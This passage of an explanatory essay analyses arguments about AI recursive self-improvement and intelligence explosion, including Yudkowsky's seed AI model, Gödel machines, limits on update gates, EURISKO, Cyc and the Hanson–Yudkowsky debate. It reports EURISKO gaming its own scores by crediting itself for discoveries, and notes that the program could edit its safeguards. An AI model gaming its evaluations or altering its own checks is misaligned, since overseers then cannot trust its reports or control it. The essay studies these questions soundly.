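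In the short term, computing power is constant or has a ceiling, even if that ceiling is the whole internet. It rises over months as chips improve, and sharply only once the AI can improve chips itself. Early progress therefore depends on the slope *de/di*, the extra efficiency *e* the AI gains from each extra unit of intelligence *i*. When this slope is close to zero, the AI has hit a bottleneck. Yudkowsky thought it might get past some bottlenecks by searching ten times as widely and running ten times as slowly. That might not work if the cause lay deep in the architecture.

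He used "Transcend Point" for the stage at which each gain in intelligence yields enough extra efficiency to produce another gain at least as large. He placed the "Singularity Point" later, at the stage where the AI's gains also bring it more power. He left open whether the process would then continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or die out at some level unimaginably far above human intelligence.

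Yudkowsky guessed that the Transcend Point would come when the AI understood its own architecture. It would then be able to design new abilities instead of only optimising the parts it had. EURISKO was a precedent for getting stuck before this point, since it had the acknowledged weakness that it could not program new domains for itself. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to stall there, then rise suddenly from below human level to well above it.

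### The gains as a series

The model contains no numbers, but it is easy to add some. Suppose the first round of self-improvement raises the AI's intelligence by one unit, and each later gain is *r* times the one before. Here *r* combines two things: how much efficiency the AI gets from extra intelligence, and how much intelligence it gets from extra efficiency. If *r* is less than 1, the gains add up to a finite total:

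1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

| r | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | no limit |

The Transcend Point is where *r* reaches 1. Below it, the gains from self-improvement shrink each round, and their total approaches a fixed multiple of the first gain. Early on, it is hard to tell whether *r* is above or below 1. After five rounds, the total is 4.1 times the first gain if *r* is 0.9, and 6.1 times if *r* is 1.1.

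In practice *r* is unlikely to stay constant, because a sensible system makes the easy improvements first. Suppose *r* starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.1 each round. The gains are then 1, 1.1, 1.1, 0.99, 0.79 and so on, for a total of about 6.1. That is less than a constant *r* of 0.9 would have produced, even though *r* started above the threshold. Early acceleration is therefore weak evidence that the process will sustain itself.

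The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives an example in which *r* is low from the start. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), he imagines applying a supercompiler, a program that optimises other programs, to its own code. It might become 20% more efficient on the first pass and 3% on the second, and stop improving a few passes later. These illustrative figures correspond to an *r* of 0.15.

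The value of *r* can also rise, and Yudkowsky was counting on this when he expected an understanding of architecture to set off the sudden climb. In a follow-up post, he described the trajectory as "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He argued that each gain either sustains the reaction or doesn't, so slow improvement would come only from human intervention or added power. But an *r* of 0.99 would eventually multiply the first gain by 100, through a long series of slowly shrinking steps. He gave no strong reason to rule out such values. When the economist Robin Hanson called the feedback argument muddled, Yudkowsky restated it in *AI big wins* (1998) in much the same terms, with "optimization" in place of efficiency.

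The value of *r* also depends on how one measures intelligence. If an AI can solve 100 problems, then 200, 400 and 800, its gains double each round and *r* is 2. On a scale that counts each doubling as one step, the same AI has an *r* of 1. Any estimate of *r* therefore needs a specified scale, and the 1998 model doesn't include one.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

In 2002, Yudkowsky focused less on curves and more on what was doing the improving. He argued that human evolution was weak self-improvement, as human culture is. Each adaptation for intelligence or language opened up new possibilities for natural selection, and the changes came faster and faster, but selection remained blind and did not become any smarter.

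In strong self-improvement, a seed AI would redesign itself one component at a time. Suppose it improves the way it retrieves memories. Because the AI has now partly designed that component, any later gain in its general intelligence may let it improve the component again. If it has redesigned only a few small parts of itself, these second-round gains will also be small and may not lead to a third round. In the series, *r* therefore depends partly on how much of itself the AI has already redesigned.

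Yudkowsky did not think the exponential growth of human culture was a guide to how fast a seed AI would improve. Culture grew through minds that were already powerful, whereas a seed AI would start with a very weak mind. Its growth might therefore be slower than exponential at first and faster than exponential later.

Yudkowsky compared the ladder, where each rung has to reveal enough improvements to reach the next, to a line of dominoes. He argued that people may have a fair sense of what one improvement will do, but that this gives them little idea of how many others it will set off. The 1998 version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" already had a section on "domino enhancement", according to the contents list he posted.

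### Four sets of stages

The 2002 paper divides the development of a seed AI into stages, or "epochs", and gives four separate sets of them.

One set concerns how well the AI understands code. At first the AI can change code only in ways that leave the algorithm the same, as a compiler does. It then learns to recognise when two different programs serve the same purpose. Next it can connect simple measures of usefulness, such as how quickly a concept comes to mind, to particular algorithms. Finally, it can trace how its source code produces its intelligence and invent a new process that contributes to that intelligence.

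Another set of epochs concerns what limits self-improvement. In the first, the AI has rigid routines that run out of improvements to make. In the second, it can search for improvements, but each further gain takes exponentially more computing power. In the third, it can always see plenty of improvements, but most are minor, and only the programmers can open up new kinds. In the fourth, the AI's own changes sometimes open up new kinds. The epochs for overall intelligence run from tools, whose behaviour programmers specify directly, through "prehuman" systems with some mind-like behaviour, to the infrahuman AI that Yudkowsky expected to excel in a few domains.

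The remaining set concerns how the work is divided between people and the AI:

| Epoch | What the AI contributes | What the programmers contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No more than an optimizing compiler would | All improvements in design |
| 2 | Improvements to a handful of components | Most of the progress; their major advances occasionally trigger further improvements by the AI |
| 3 | A significant share of the work | The creativity behind almost all overall progress |
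| 4 | The same kinds of improvement as the programmers make | Better improvements, or more time spent on them |

The programmers are ahead of the AI in every row. Yudkowsky pointed out that the obvious next stages were missing, in which the AI would catch up with the programmers and then overtake them. He said that the field treated talk of such stages as taboo.

The distinction between the sets matters for the bootstrapping claim because an AI in the third row could do much of the programming while people still found every new kind of improvement. Its contribution would be large, but its *r* could still be close to zero. How much of the work present-day systems do and how much they speed up progress are also separate measurements from *r*.

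None of these stages removes the need to build general intelligence first. Yudkowsky wrote, "We cannot rely on exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core." He conceded that an unintelligent process could produce general intelligence in theory, given enough time, because evolution had done so. He found this disturbing because he could not think of a way to make such a process share human moral concerns.

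### Would an AI linger at human level?

The philosopher Max More accepted that human-level AI would arrive but doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superhuman intelligence. He noted that most people who heard Vinge's argument doubted only that human-level AI would arrive. Yudkowsky called More's objection the best anyone had raised, and *Singularity Analysis* opens with his answer to it.

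Part of the answer was the AI Advantage, the combination of conscious thought and fast search. With it, an AI that had every human ability would program better than the people who wrote it, and so be more than skilled enough to improve human-level abilities. This makes it unlikely that a system would exactly match people, but it can be somewhat better without becoming drastically better.

Yudkowsky then gave a stronger version of More's argument. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, which could be a coincidence or a sign of a barrier that every mind runs into. He wrote that the human level was a reasonable guess for where AIs would stop, because all other minds had stopped there. His own "Algernon's Law" also supported More's argument. It holds that any simple, major improvement to human intelligence without a serious drawback would already have evolved.

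He replied that people have never been inside a loop of this kind, because a genetically directed process wires the brain and a person's intelligence has no part in it. The human level might show where that process gets stuck, but it is little evidence about a mind that can redesign itself. Brains might also have stopped growing because extra neurons used too much energy. The reply weakens the evidence for a barrier at human level, but it is not evidence that *r* would be above 1 there.

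Yudkowsky conceded more than once that More "could be right" and described how. If a crude seed AI needed a hundred times the brain's computing power, it would have enormous room to grow once it became more efficient. But if programmers were more efficient than the brain's wiring process, the AI might reach human-level ability on a tenth of the brain's power, with no spare hardware and no further efficiency to find. It could then stay at human level for years, through two or three doublings of computing power. He thought ten years was the upper limit but didn't derive the figure. At one doubling every eighteen months, ten years would multiply computing power by about a hundred.

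By 2002, Yudkowsky's main argument was that it would be a strange coincidence if all the ways an AI could improve stopped working at exactly the human level. He pointed out that humans are the first species on Earth able to ask about intelligence, so they are at the lowest level that permits the question, and nothing suggests that this is also the highest level possible. AIs would also run on different hardware and come from a different design process. He concluded that AI could remain weaker or stronger than people, but could not stay at the human level.

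This is a good argument against a permanent halt at the human level. It works equally well if people do all the improving, because a system they steadily improve will also pass through the human range without stopping. The argument therefore doesn't help show that the AI would take over the work. It also assumes that the AI's limits have nothing to do with people, which might be false if the AI learned mainly from human examples.

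### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

A decade later, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast the question in economic terms. A system that does intellectual work can invest some of it in better algorithms, faster computers or more of them, which let it do more intellectual work. The issue is how large the return on that investment is and whether it stays large. The philosopher David Chalmers had stated one possible answer as a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design, which corresponds to an *r* of 1 in the series.

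Yudkowsky illustrated the threshold with the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The team withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. Each time, the neutron level rose and then flattened out, until *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to, reached 1.0006 and the neutron level kept climbing.

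The neutron level took two minutes to double because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, when other fission products broke down. Without them, a reaction with the same multiplication factor, *k*, would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast, so *k* alone does not determine the speed. An AI that could reinvest by rewriting its software would be like the faster reaction, and one that had to wait for new chip factories would be like the slower one. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, and noted that uranium does not try to push the control rod back out.

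He then described three cases. In one, the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 because most problems need exponentially more work for each further gain of the same size. If 1,000 units of work yield a return equal to their natural logarithm, the return is 6.908. Adding those 6.908 units to the original work raises the return to only 6.915, and further rounds make almost no difference. In this case, millions of artificial geniuses would accomplish little more than one would.

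In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, *k* is slightly above 1, as in the world economy, and AI speeds up growth gradually without any single system pulling ahead. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.

In the "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest quickly. The argument is that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so returns on improving brains did not shrink drastically. People have never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to make their brains larger or faster, but an AI could. Yudkowsky himself called this version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also only indirect evidence of what a designer could find in itself, because it concerns what natural selection could find over millions of years.

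The paper does not settle which case is right. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its return curves and say which historical facts would refute them.

### A machine that proves its rewrites

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a formal version of a seed AI, the Gödel machine, in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. The machine starts with a program in two parts. One works on the machine's task, and the other searches for proofs. The machine also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function, which measures how well it is doing.

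The searcher produces pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof. It carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that:

expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of continuing to search

The rewrite may change any part of the software, including the proof searcher. Continuing to search might turn up something better later, so a proof that rewriting now is better than continuing to search also shows that it is better than waiting for any alternative. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal. Theorists still use the idea as a reference point, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) aims to prove that its own scheme for introspective self-improvement is equivalent to Schmidhuber's.

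The theorem guarantees that each rewrite is good, but not that another will follow. A Gödel machine that never finds a proof runs its original program forever. It must also ignore every improvement that it can't prove useful, and Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

The practical problem is how long the search takes. Listing every possible proof in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher does better by testing short programs that generate proofs, and giving each a share of the time that depends on its length. But if the right program has 20 instructions, each from a set of ten, its share is one part in 10²⁰. If it needs one second to run, the search takes about 3 trillion years. Computer scientists can still call the method optimal, because this slowdown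 doesn't grow as the task gets harder. The machine could in principle rewrite the searcher to be faster, but the slow searcher would first have to find a proof that justifies the rewrite.

Some improvements would be easy to prove, such as Schmidhuber's example of doubling the speed of a subroutine, which is the sort of change a compiler makes. It is much harder to prove that a new way of learning will do better in the outside world, because the axioms would have to describe that world well enough. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with statistical evidence that a change helps, at some risk of adopting bad changes or missing good ones. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) reports that other systems have edited their own code and raised their benchmark scores without proving anything.

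### Which theoretical limits matter?

Yampolskiy collected the objections to recursive self-improvement from physics, logic and computer science. Some correctly identify limits, but those limits are too distant to matter. For example, physics limits how much any computer can calculate, and a program that plays checkers perfectly can't get better at it. Yampolskiy concluded that existing systems are probably so far below the physical limits that self-improvement that eventually stopped could still look like superintelligence to people.

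Other objections in his catalogue would rule out even ordinary improvements. One involves a program that cannot solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. Since the rewriting was part of the program's own work, the program could supposedly solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. This shows only that the ability was latent. A program may need an hour to build a table that lets it answer in a second, and the table is still an improvement. Another objection is that producing intelligence is like perpetual motion, but nobody has found a conservation law for intelligence.

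The "no free lunch" theorems show that no search method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. They rule out an efficient search through possible minds only if the searcher knows nothing about those minds. A seed AI would know a lot about its own code, and the problems it faced would not be a random sample of all possible problems.

Yampolskiy also lists what he calls the "Munchausen obstacle", after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain, and a system might likewise be too complex to understand itself, perhaps more so as it grew. This is a serious problem for any plan that requires complete self-understanding. But programmers often improve one part of a system that none of them understands as a whole, and Yudkowsky expected a young seed AI to work the same way.

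Checking the improvements is harder. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every nontrivial property of a program's behaviour, including whether it is an improvement. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply this to an automatic gate that accepts or rejects proposed updates. They construct an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

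A gate can avoid this trap by rejecting every update it can't verify, as a Gödel machine does, but it will then miss some real improvements. Alternatively, it can limit both the number of proposals it judges and the length of the tests. Moser and colleagues show that this restores the guarantees, but only for the test score. They also construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score. If the test lasts ten minutes, for example, each update might do better for ten minutes and worse from then on, so the measured *r* would look healthy while the system deteriorated.

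This limit matters far more in practice than the impossibility result, because every real project relies on limited tests. It is least severe for goals that are easy to measure, such as making a program faster without changing its output, and most severe for general intelligence, where, as Yampolskiy notes, a change may help at chess and hurt at poker, and the system would have to test for abilities beyond its own. Small undetected errors could also build up. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of introducing a serious hidden fault, the chance that a hundred rewrites introduce none is about 37%.

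Two related problems apply mainly to systems that require proof. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove its own soundness, so a machine cannot fully certify a successor that reasons as it does. In the "procrastination paradox", a machine keeps putting off a useful change because making it later is just as good. A machine that accepts good evidence can proceed without full certification, and it has no reason to wait if delay has any disadvantage.

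The last limit is on how much information a program can gain by rewriting itself. The programmer Matt Mahoney considered a program that does this repeatedly with no outside input. Anyone who has the first version can recreate the *n*th by running the process *n* times, so the only extra information they need is *n*. After a million rewrites, that comes to about 20 bits, less than three letters of ordinary computer text. The later version may be much faster or more useful, since a short program can have consequences that take a long time to work out. But it cannot have learned many arbitrary facts about the world without observing the world or being told them.

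## The view that ability comes from knowledge and training, not self-redesign

The rival view of AI progress starts from the premise that a program can't learn arbitrary facts by rewriting itself, so most of what an expert knows has to reach it from outside. Its supporters think a system becomes capable mainly by acquiring a great deal of knowledge, and that redesigning itself adds comparatively little. They disagree about whether that knowledge would come from human typists, a whole economy or raw data. Douglas Lenat adopted this view after years of work on EURISKO, the program Yudkowsky considered the best existing example of a seed AI.

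### How AM and EURISKO worked

Lenat's earlier program, AM, looked for new ideas in mathematics. It started with about a hundred simple concepts and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try and what counts as interesting. Each concept's definition was a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp. AM altered these definitions and examined the results. For example, its definition of a set of sets checked that something was a set and that each of its members was also a set. By replacing "set" with "list", AM got the definition of a list of lists, and could then search for examples and for patterns among them. It eventually reached arithmetic.

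AM could not invent good heuristics for the new fields it opened up, and it ran out of useful things to do. To fix this, Lenat made heuristics another subject for the program to explore. In EURISKO, which he conceived in 1976, a heuristic had the same format as any other concept, with labelled "slots" for its conditions, actions and record of success. One heuristic could therefore examine, alter or delete another.

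*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the EURISKO program tried to generalise a heuristic called H12, which had often been useful, because another heuristic recommended generalising anything with a good record. EURISKO changed an "and" in H12's conditions to "or". The new conditions marked H12 as relevant much more often, but it never actually was, so EURISKO deleted the new version. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, tried them out, and kept one that prohibited this kind of change to a heuristic's conditions, which made the program slightly better at changing itself.

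### The Traveller contests

EURISKO is best known for winning a war game. In the national tournament of Traveller, a science fiction game, each player designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that players had to consider about fifty factors to design one ship. With ten options for each factor, there would be 10⁵⁰ possible ships.

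Lenat gave EURISKO 146 concepts describing the game and a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. The program altered the fleet, simulated battles against earlier versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules that guided the next round. It ran for 1,300 hours, enough time for 2,600 to 39,000 battles at 2 to 30 minutes each.

Most players at the 1981 tournament brought about twenty ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, the opponent sank about 15 of EURISKO's ships and lost 5, which left 81 ships against 15. Three exchanges later, 46 ships faced 1. EURISKO won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers then changed the rules, and in 1982 EURISKO won again with a fleet of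 fast ships that had no armour.

Some of EURISKO's winning ideas depended on small details of the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so that after the first hit a ship still had enough crew to fight on as before. Lenat thought the program's lack of common sense helped it here, because most human designers were applying rules that hold in real warfare. A program far less intelligent than its opponents had found regularities they had missed. But few people had explored the rulebook, and Lenat said most of these regularities had little application to real navies.

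Lenat also gave EURISKO a lot of help. About every twelve hours of running time, he went through the results, removed heuristics he considered wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO about 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone.

### Why the self-improvement ran out

Lenat came to believe that AM had worked partly by luck. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so many mathematical ideas have very short definitions in it. A small change to one of these definitions often produces another meaningful idea, even if the program doesn't understand either of them. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same kinds of change worked less well. Lenat and Brown discuss this explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) and ask where the meaning of such a program's discoveries lies.

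Heuristics do not fit Lisp naturally. Many of EURISKO's early heuristics had conditions or actions more than a page long, and altering them almost always produced useless results. Over about six years, Lenat divided them into smaller, more specific slots, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Alterations then began to produce useful heuristics. EURISKO could define new slots itself, but a person had found the main improvement, a better language for describing heuristics. Even with that language, EURISKO found only 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot in 500 hours of work on mathematics, and none of the heuristics was a powerful one specific to the field.

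EURISKO's work on code bears directly on the narrow claim. Lisp has a quick test of equality called EQ and a more general one called EQUAL. EURISKO found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and tried running EQ first to save time. To Lenat's surprise, this made EQUAL faster, because that version of Lisp had a small bug. The change exposed the bug, which programmers had overlooked, and Lisp's developers then fixed it. But when EURISKO replaced EQUAL with EQ in its own code, most of the changes introduced bugs and a few were improvements. Its attempts to rewrite its own control code, which determined what it did next, always caused bugs.

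Lenat explained that a large program has thousands of parts in an unstable balance, so almost any random change will break it. EURISKO did better with code in small slots, where it had information about what each piece was for and roughly how long it should take to run. This also partly supports Yudkowsky, since a codic modality was supposed to provide that kind of understanding for a whole program.

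EURISKO could also improve its scores without improving its work. One new heuristic quickly reached 999, nearly the highest possible value. Lenat eventually found that whenever the program made a promising conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program could also have modified any safeguard he wrote, so he had to make part of the code impossible for it to change.

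Other researchers doubted that anyone could learn much from programs like these. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that the techniques behind AM's impressive performance were "somewhat obscure". The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Such studies may now be easier, because the source code of AM, and possibly of EURISKO, has turned up in public archives, according to *Found*, a notice on a retrocomputing forum. Until someone runs those studies, Lenat's diagnosis is the well-informed opinion of the person who built the programs, and it could be wrong.

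### Lenat's turn to Cyc

Lenat concluded that his programs had known too little to learn much. In *CYC* (1985), Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd argue that people usually learn something new by relating it to something they already know, so a learner with almost no knowledge has nothing to build on. Their answer was Cyc, a project to write down a large part of human common sense in a form a computer could use.

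*On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, a 1987 paper by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, argues that a system is competent primarily because of the specific knowledge it can apply to a problem. Its best example is Dendral, a program for working out the structure of molecules. For a molecule with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, there were 42,867,912 structures to consider if the program knew only the limits of three-dimensional space. Knowledge of how atoms bond reduced this to 14,715,814, and rules for interpreting one kind of laboratory measurement left 1,284,792. Adding basic chemical principles and rules for a second kind of measurement left only one structure, so a better search method would not have helped.

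Lenat and Feigenbaum went further and proposed that intelligent behaviour needs no sophisticated control structure that researchers have yet to discover. Yudkowsky thought almost the opposite. But Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that human babies don't start from nothing, since evolution has given them brains suited to learning and senses that pick out edges, shapes and motion. Yudkowsky wanted to give an AI the same kind of head start with code.

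Lenat also expected a feedback loop, in which learning would accelerate as a system's knowledge grew. He compared EURISKO to a campfire that was too small and too far from the trees to start a blaze. He thought bootstrapping was possible, but only after people had done the enormous work of building a large "seed" of knowledge by hand. The system could then learn by reading, and eventually by doing its own research. In the series from the previous section, the ratio *r* would depend mainly on how much the system knew.

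Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that writing under a million entries would take about 200 person-years over a decade and cost $50 million. Lenat (1995) described this as priming the pump. According to *Knowledge (XXG)*, a copy of Wikipedia, his team had spent about 2,000 person-years and written some 24 million rules and assertions by 2017. That was ten times the labour and at least 24 times the entries, and the system was still not acquiring knowledge by itself. This counts against writing knowledge by hand, but it doesn't show that knowledge was the wrong thing to look for.

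Yudkowsky read the same history differently. In 2008, he suggested that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and he thought Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc. On this reading, EURISKO stalled because each improvement led to too few others, and the field should have looked for a better design instead of dropping the approach. Researchers could have tested the two explanations by giving EURISKO a hundred times more knowledge without changing its design, or by improving the design without adding knowledge. Nobody seems to have tried either on a serious scale.

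### Hanson's argument from the economy

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would outpace the rest of the world. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the best ones secret and plans to continue until it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

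Hanson accepted that tools often improve one another, but said that these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially. He thought Douglas Engelbart's research team was the closest thing to a real UberTool. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a head start on the most powerful invention of the century and an explicit plan to use its tools to improve its tools. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without becoming radically productive.

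Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have gained much by travelling forward in time to see modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones accumulate as a large community builds and uses the tools. Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way, with most progress coming from content such as facts, skills and specialised methods. He thought insights into the overall architecture of a mind would be rare and that most would bring only modest gains. A project that kept to itself would then fall behind an economy whose members could buy, copy and combine one another's work. For similar reasons, Hanson was sympathetic to Lenat, and he titled one post "I Heart Cyc".

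Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was barely a loop, because a mouse doesn't improve the brain of the person using it. Suppose a tool designer spends a fifth of their time operating the computer and the rest thinking. Even an interface that cut the operating time to zero would make the designer only 25% more productive. An AI that improved its own thinking could speed up the other four-fifths as well.

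Yudkowsky also argued from the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two species separated only a few million years ago and have brains of broadly similar design, although the human brain is three or four times larger. Yet only humans have been to the Moon. Our ancestors didn't get their better brains by trading parts with other apes, so a few changes within one lineage must have made an enormous difference. He also pointed out that one abstract idea, such as calculus, can help solve a huge number of problems. If so, counting insights is misleading, because some make thousands of others easy to find.

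Hanson attributed human success to culture. Once people could reliably learn from one another, they could accumulate useful knowledge over thousands of generations, whereas each chimpanzee had to start nearly from scratch. This explanation fits the long delay between the arrival of modern human brains and the invention of farming. It also means that the step from chimpanzee to human might be hard to repeat, since an AI would begin in a world where people already share knowledge.

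The chimpanzee comparison shows that architecture can matter a great deal, because a chimpanzee brought up among people still doesn't learn calculus. But like Yudkowsky's later argument from *Homo erectus*, it concerns the improvements natural selection could find, not those a mind could find in itself. Culture is a better explanation of why humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees than of why an AI would have to depend on the human economy, because an AI could copy much of what people have published and then work alone.

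On Econlib (2013), the economist Bryan Caplan took Hanson's side but doubted that superintelligence was plausible. He observed that even brilliant people who spend their lives studying intelligence don't become more intelligent, and that self-reinforcing processes in the real world always level off. Several readers gave the familiar replies that people can't edit their own brains and that a process may level off far above the human range.

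### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for the Keras programming library, made a broader case in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is situated, meaning that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment and a culture. He asked readers to imagine a human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, where it might not survive more than a few days. In his view, most human ability is stored outside the brain in books, tools and institutions, so improving one brain would achieve little if everything around it stayed the same.

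Chollet then turned to science, which he thought was probably the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI. Scientific discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. The number of scientists has also grown greatly. Yet he judged that progress had been roughly linear, because problems get harder, researchers need longer training, and large fields are difficult to coordinate. If the effort put into a field doubled every fifteen years and the rate of discovery stayed the same, each discovery would take sixteen times as much effort after sixty years.

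Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorems. In a reply that December, Yudkowsky said that they hardly matter in a world as orderly as ours. He argued that human brains did not evolve to drive cars or fly to the Moon, yet people have done both. He concluded that some minds are much more general than others, even though all of them need an environment to learn from. A chimpanzee, for example, does not become a scientist by living in a human house, even though its body is fairly like ours.

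The record of science may also be poor evidence about a process that improves the scientist, because science, like the rest of human culture, is weak self-improvement. Whether scientific progress counts as linear depends on the scale used to measure it, as *r* does, and discovery has no agreed unit.

But some of Chollet's bottlenecks would still slow down a better scientist. Lenat and Feigenbaum made a similar point about computing power in 1987. A million people working on a cure for cancer wouldn't find one in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months or years and its results determine which experiments to do next. An AI could choose its experiments more wisely, but it would still have to wait for the cells to grow. Such delays matter much less for software changes that a computer can test in seconds.

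### Learning from data instead

Modern machine learning offers a different version of the view that knowledge comes first. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research. He found that researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This usually helped for a while, but general methods that could use more and more computing power, chiefly search and learning, did far better in the long run. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concluded that people should stop putting their own discoveries into AI systems and instead build systems that can make discoveries.

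Sutton's lesson counts equally against Cyc and the original plan for seed AI. Lenat wanted people to enter common sense by hand, and Yudkowsky wanted them to design a sense for code modeled on the visual cortex. In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the wishes they thought the evidence had ruled out. If Sutton is right, a large enough learning system can acquire both the knowledge and the perception from examples, and the people who train it don't need to understand either.

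Sutton's essay suggests another route to what Yudkowsky predicted, though it is not about seed AI. A system could learn to see patterns that people cannot by processing far more data than any person could, using a learning method that people wrote and the system never changed. The broad claim could then come true without self-redesign. Much of the narrow claim could too, if enough of the data was code, since a model might read programs better than programmers do while remaining worse than people at other things.

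This view counts more heavily against the bootstrapping claim. If ability comes mainly from data and computing power, a system that has rewritten its code still needs more of both to improve, and for now people supply them. The system might generate its own data, as game-playing programs do when they play against themselves. That works well where the rules determine who has won, but it is harder in fields where answers can only come from the outside world.

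Learning methods are also programs, and people have improved them many times. *The Bitter Lesson* does not rule out an AI that is better at improving them than its designers are. Whether that would start a self-sustaining process depends on how researchers find better methods. A more intelligent system could move quickly if they find them mainly by thinking, but if they have to run thousands of expensive experiments, the system would soon have to wait for computers, as human researchers do.

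## How much structure could a better mind find in the same data?

Thinking can replace experiments only if existing data contain more than people have learned from them. The broad claim assumes that they contain a great deal more. Yudkowsky (2008) argued for this in *That Alien Message* with a story set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein.

In the story, stars begin to brighten or dim, one roughly every second, and over a month and a half they transmit 4,194,304 bits. Researchers soon notice that each group of 32 bits resembles the one before it, and that the whole pattern roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests a grid 512 columns wide. After years of work, two theories remain: the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or it is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change according to fixed rules. Ten years later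 a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and match none of the leading automaton theories. By the fifth grid, the picture looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein came nowhere near using evidence efficiently. He imagined a superintelligence that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, and watches a falling apple through a webcam. By the third frame, he wrote, it would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis, "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but one it was directly considering. It might need only one frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends. He didn't claim that the mind would conclude from this evidence that general relativity was true.

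It takes at least three video frames to show acceleration. At thirty frames a second, an apple released from rest falls about 0.5 centimetres between the first and second frames and 1.6 centimetres between the second and third. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by roughly one part in a billion, which is less than the width of an atom over those two centimetres. The fall therefore can't provide evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's, and any reason to consider Einstein's has to come from elsewhere.

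Yudkowsky decided what the grids contained, so the story is not evidence about real data. Even in the story, the physicists can't get enough equations from two grids to describe a universe, and they have to make a major revision after the third.

### Counting the evidence

Yudkowsky accepted a limit on what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. One bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can rule out at most half of the remaining probability on average. So *k* bits can at best single out one of 2ᵏ equally likely hypotheses. Ten bits are enough for 1,024 hypotheses, and twenty are enough for 1,048,576.

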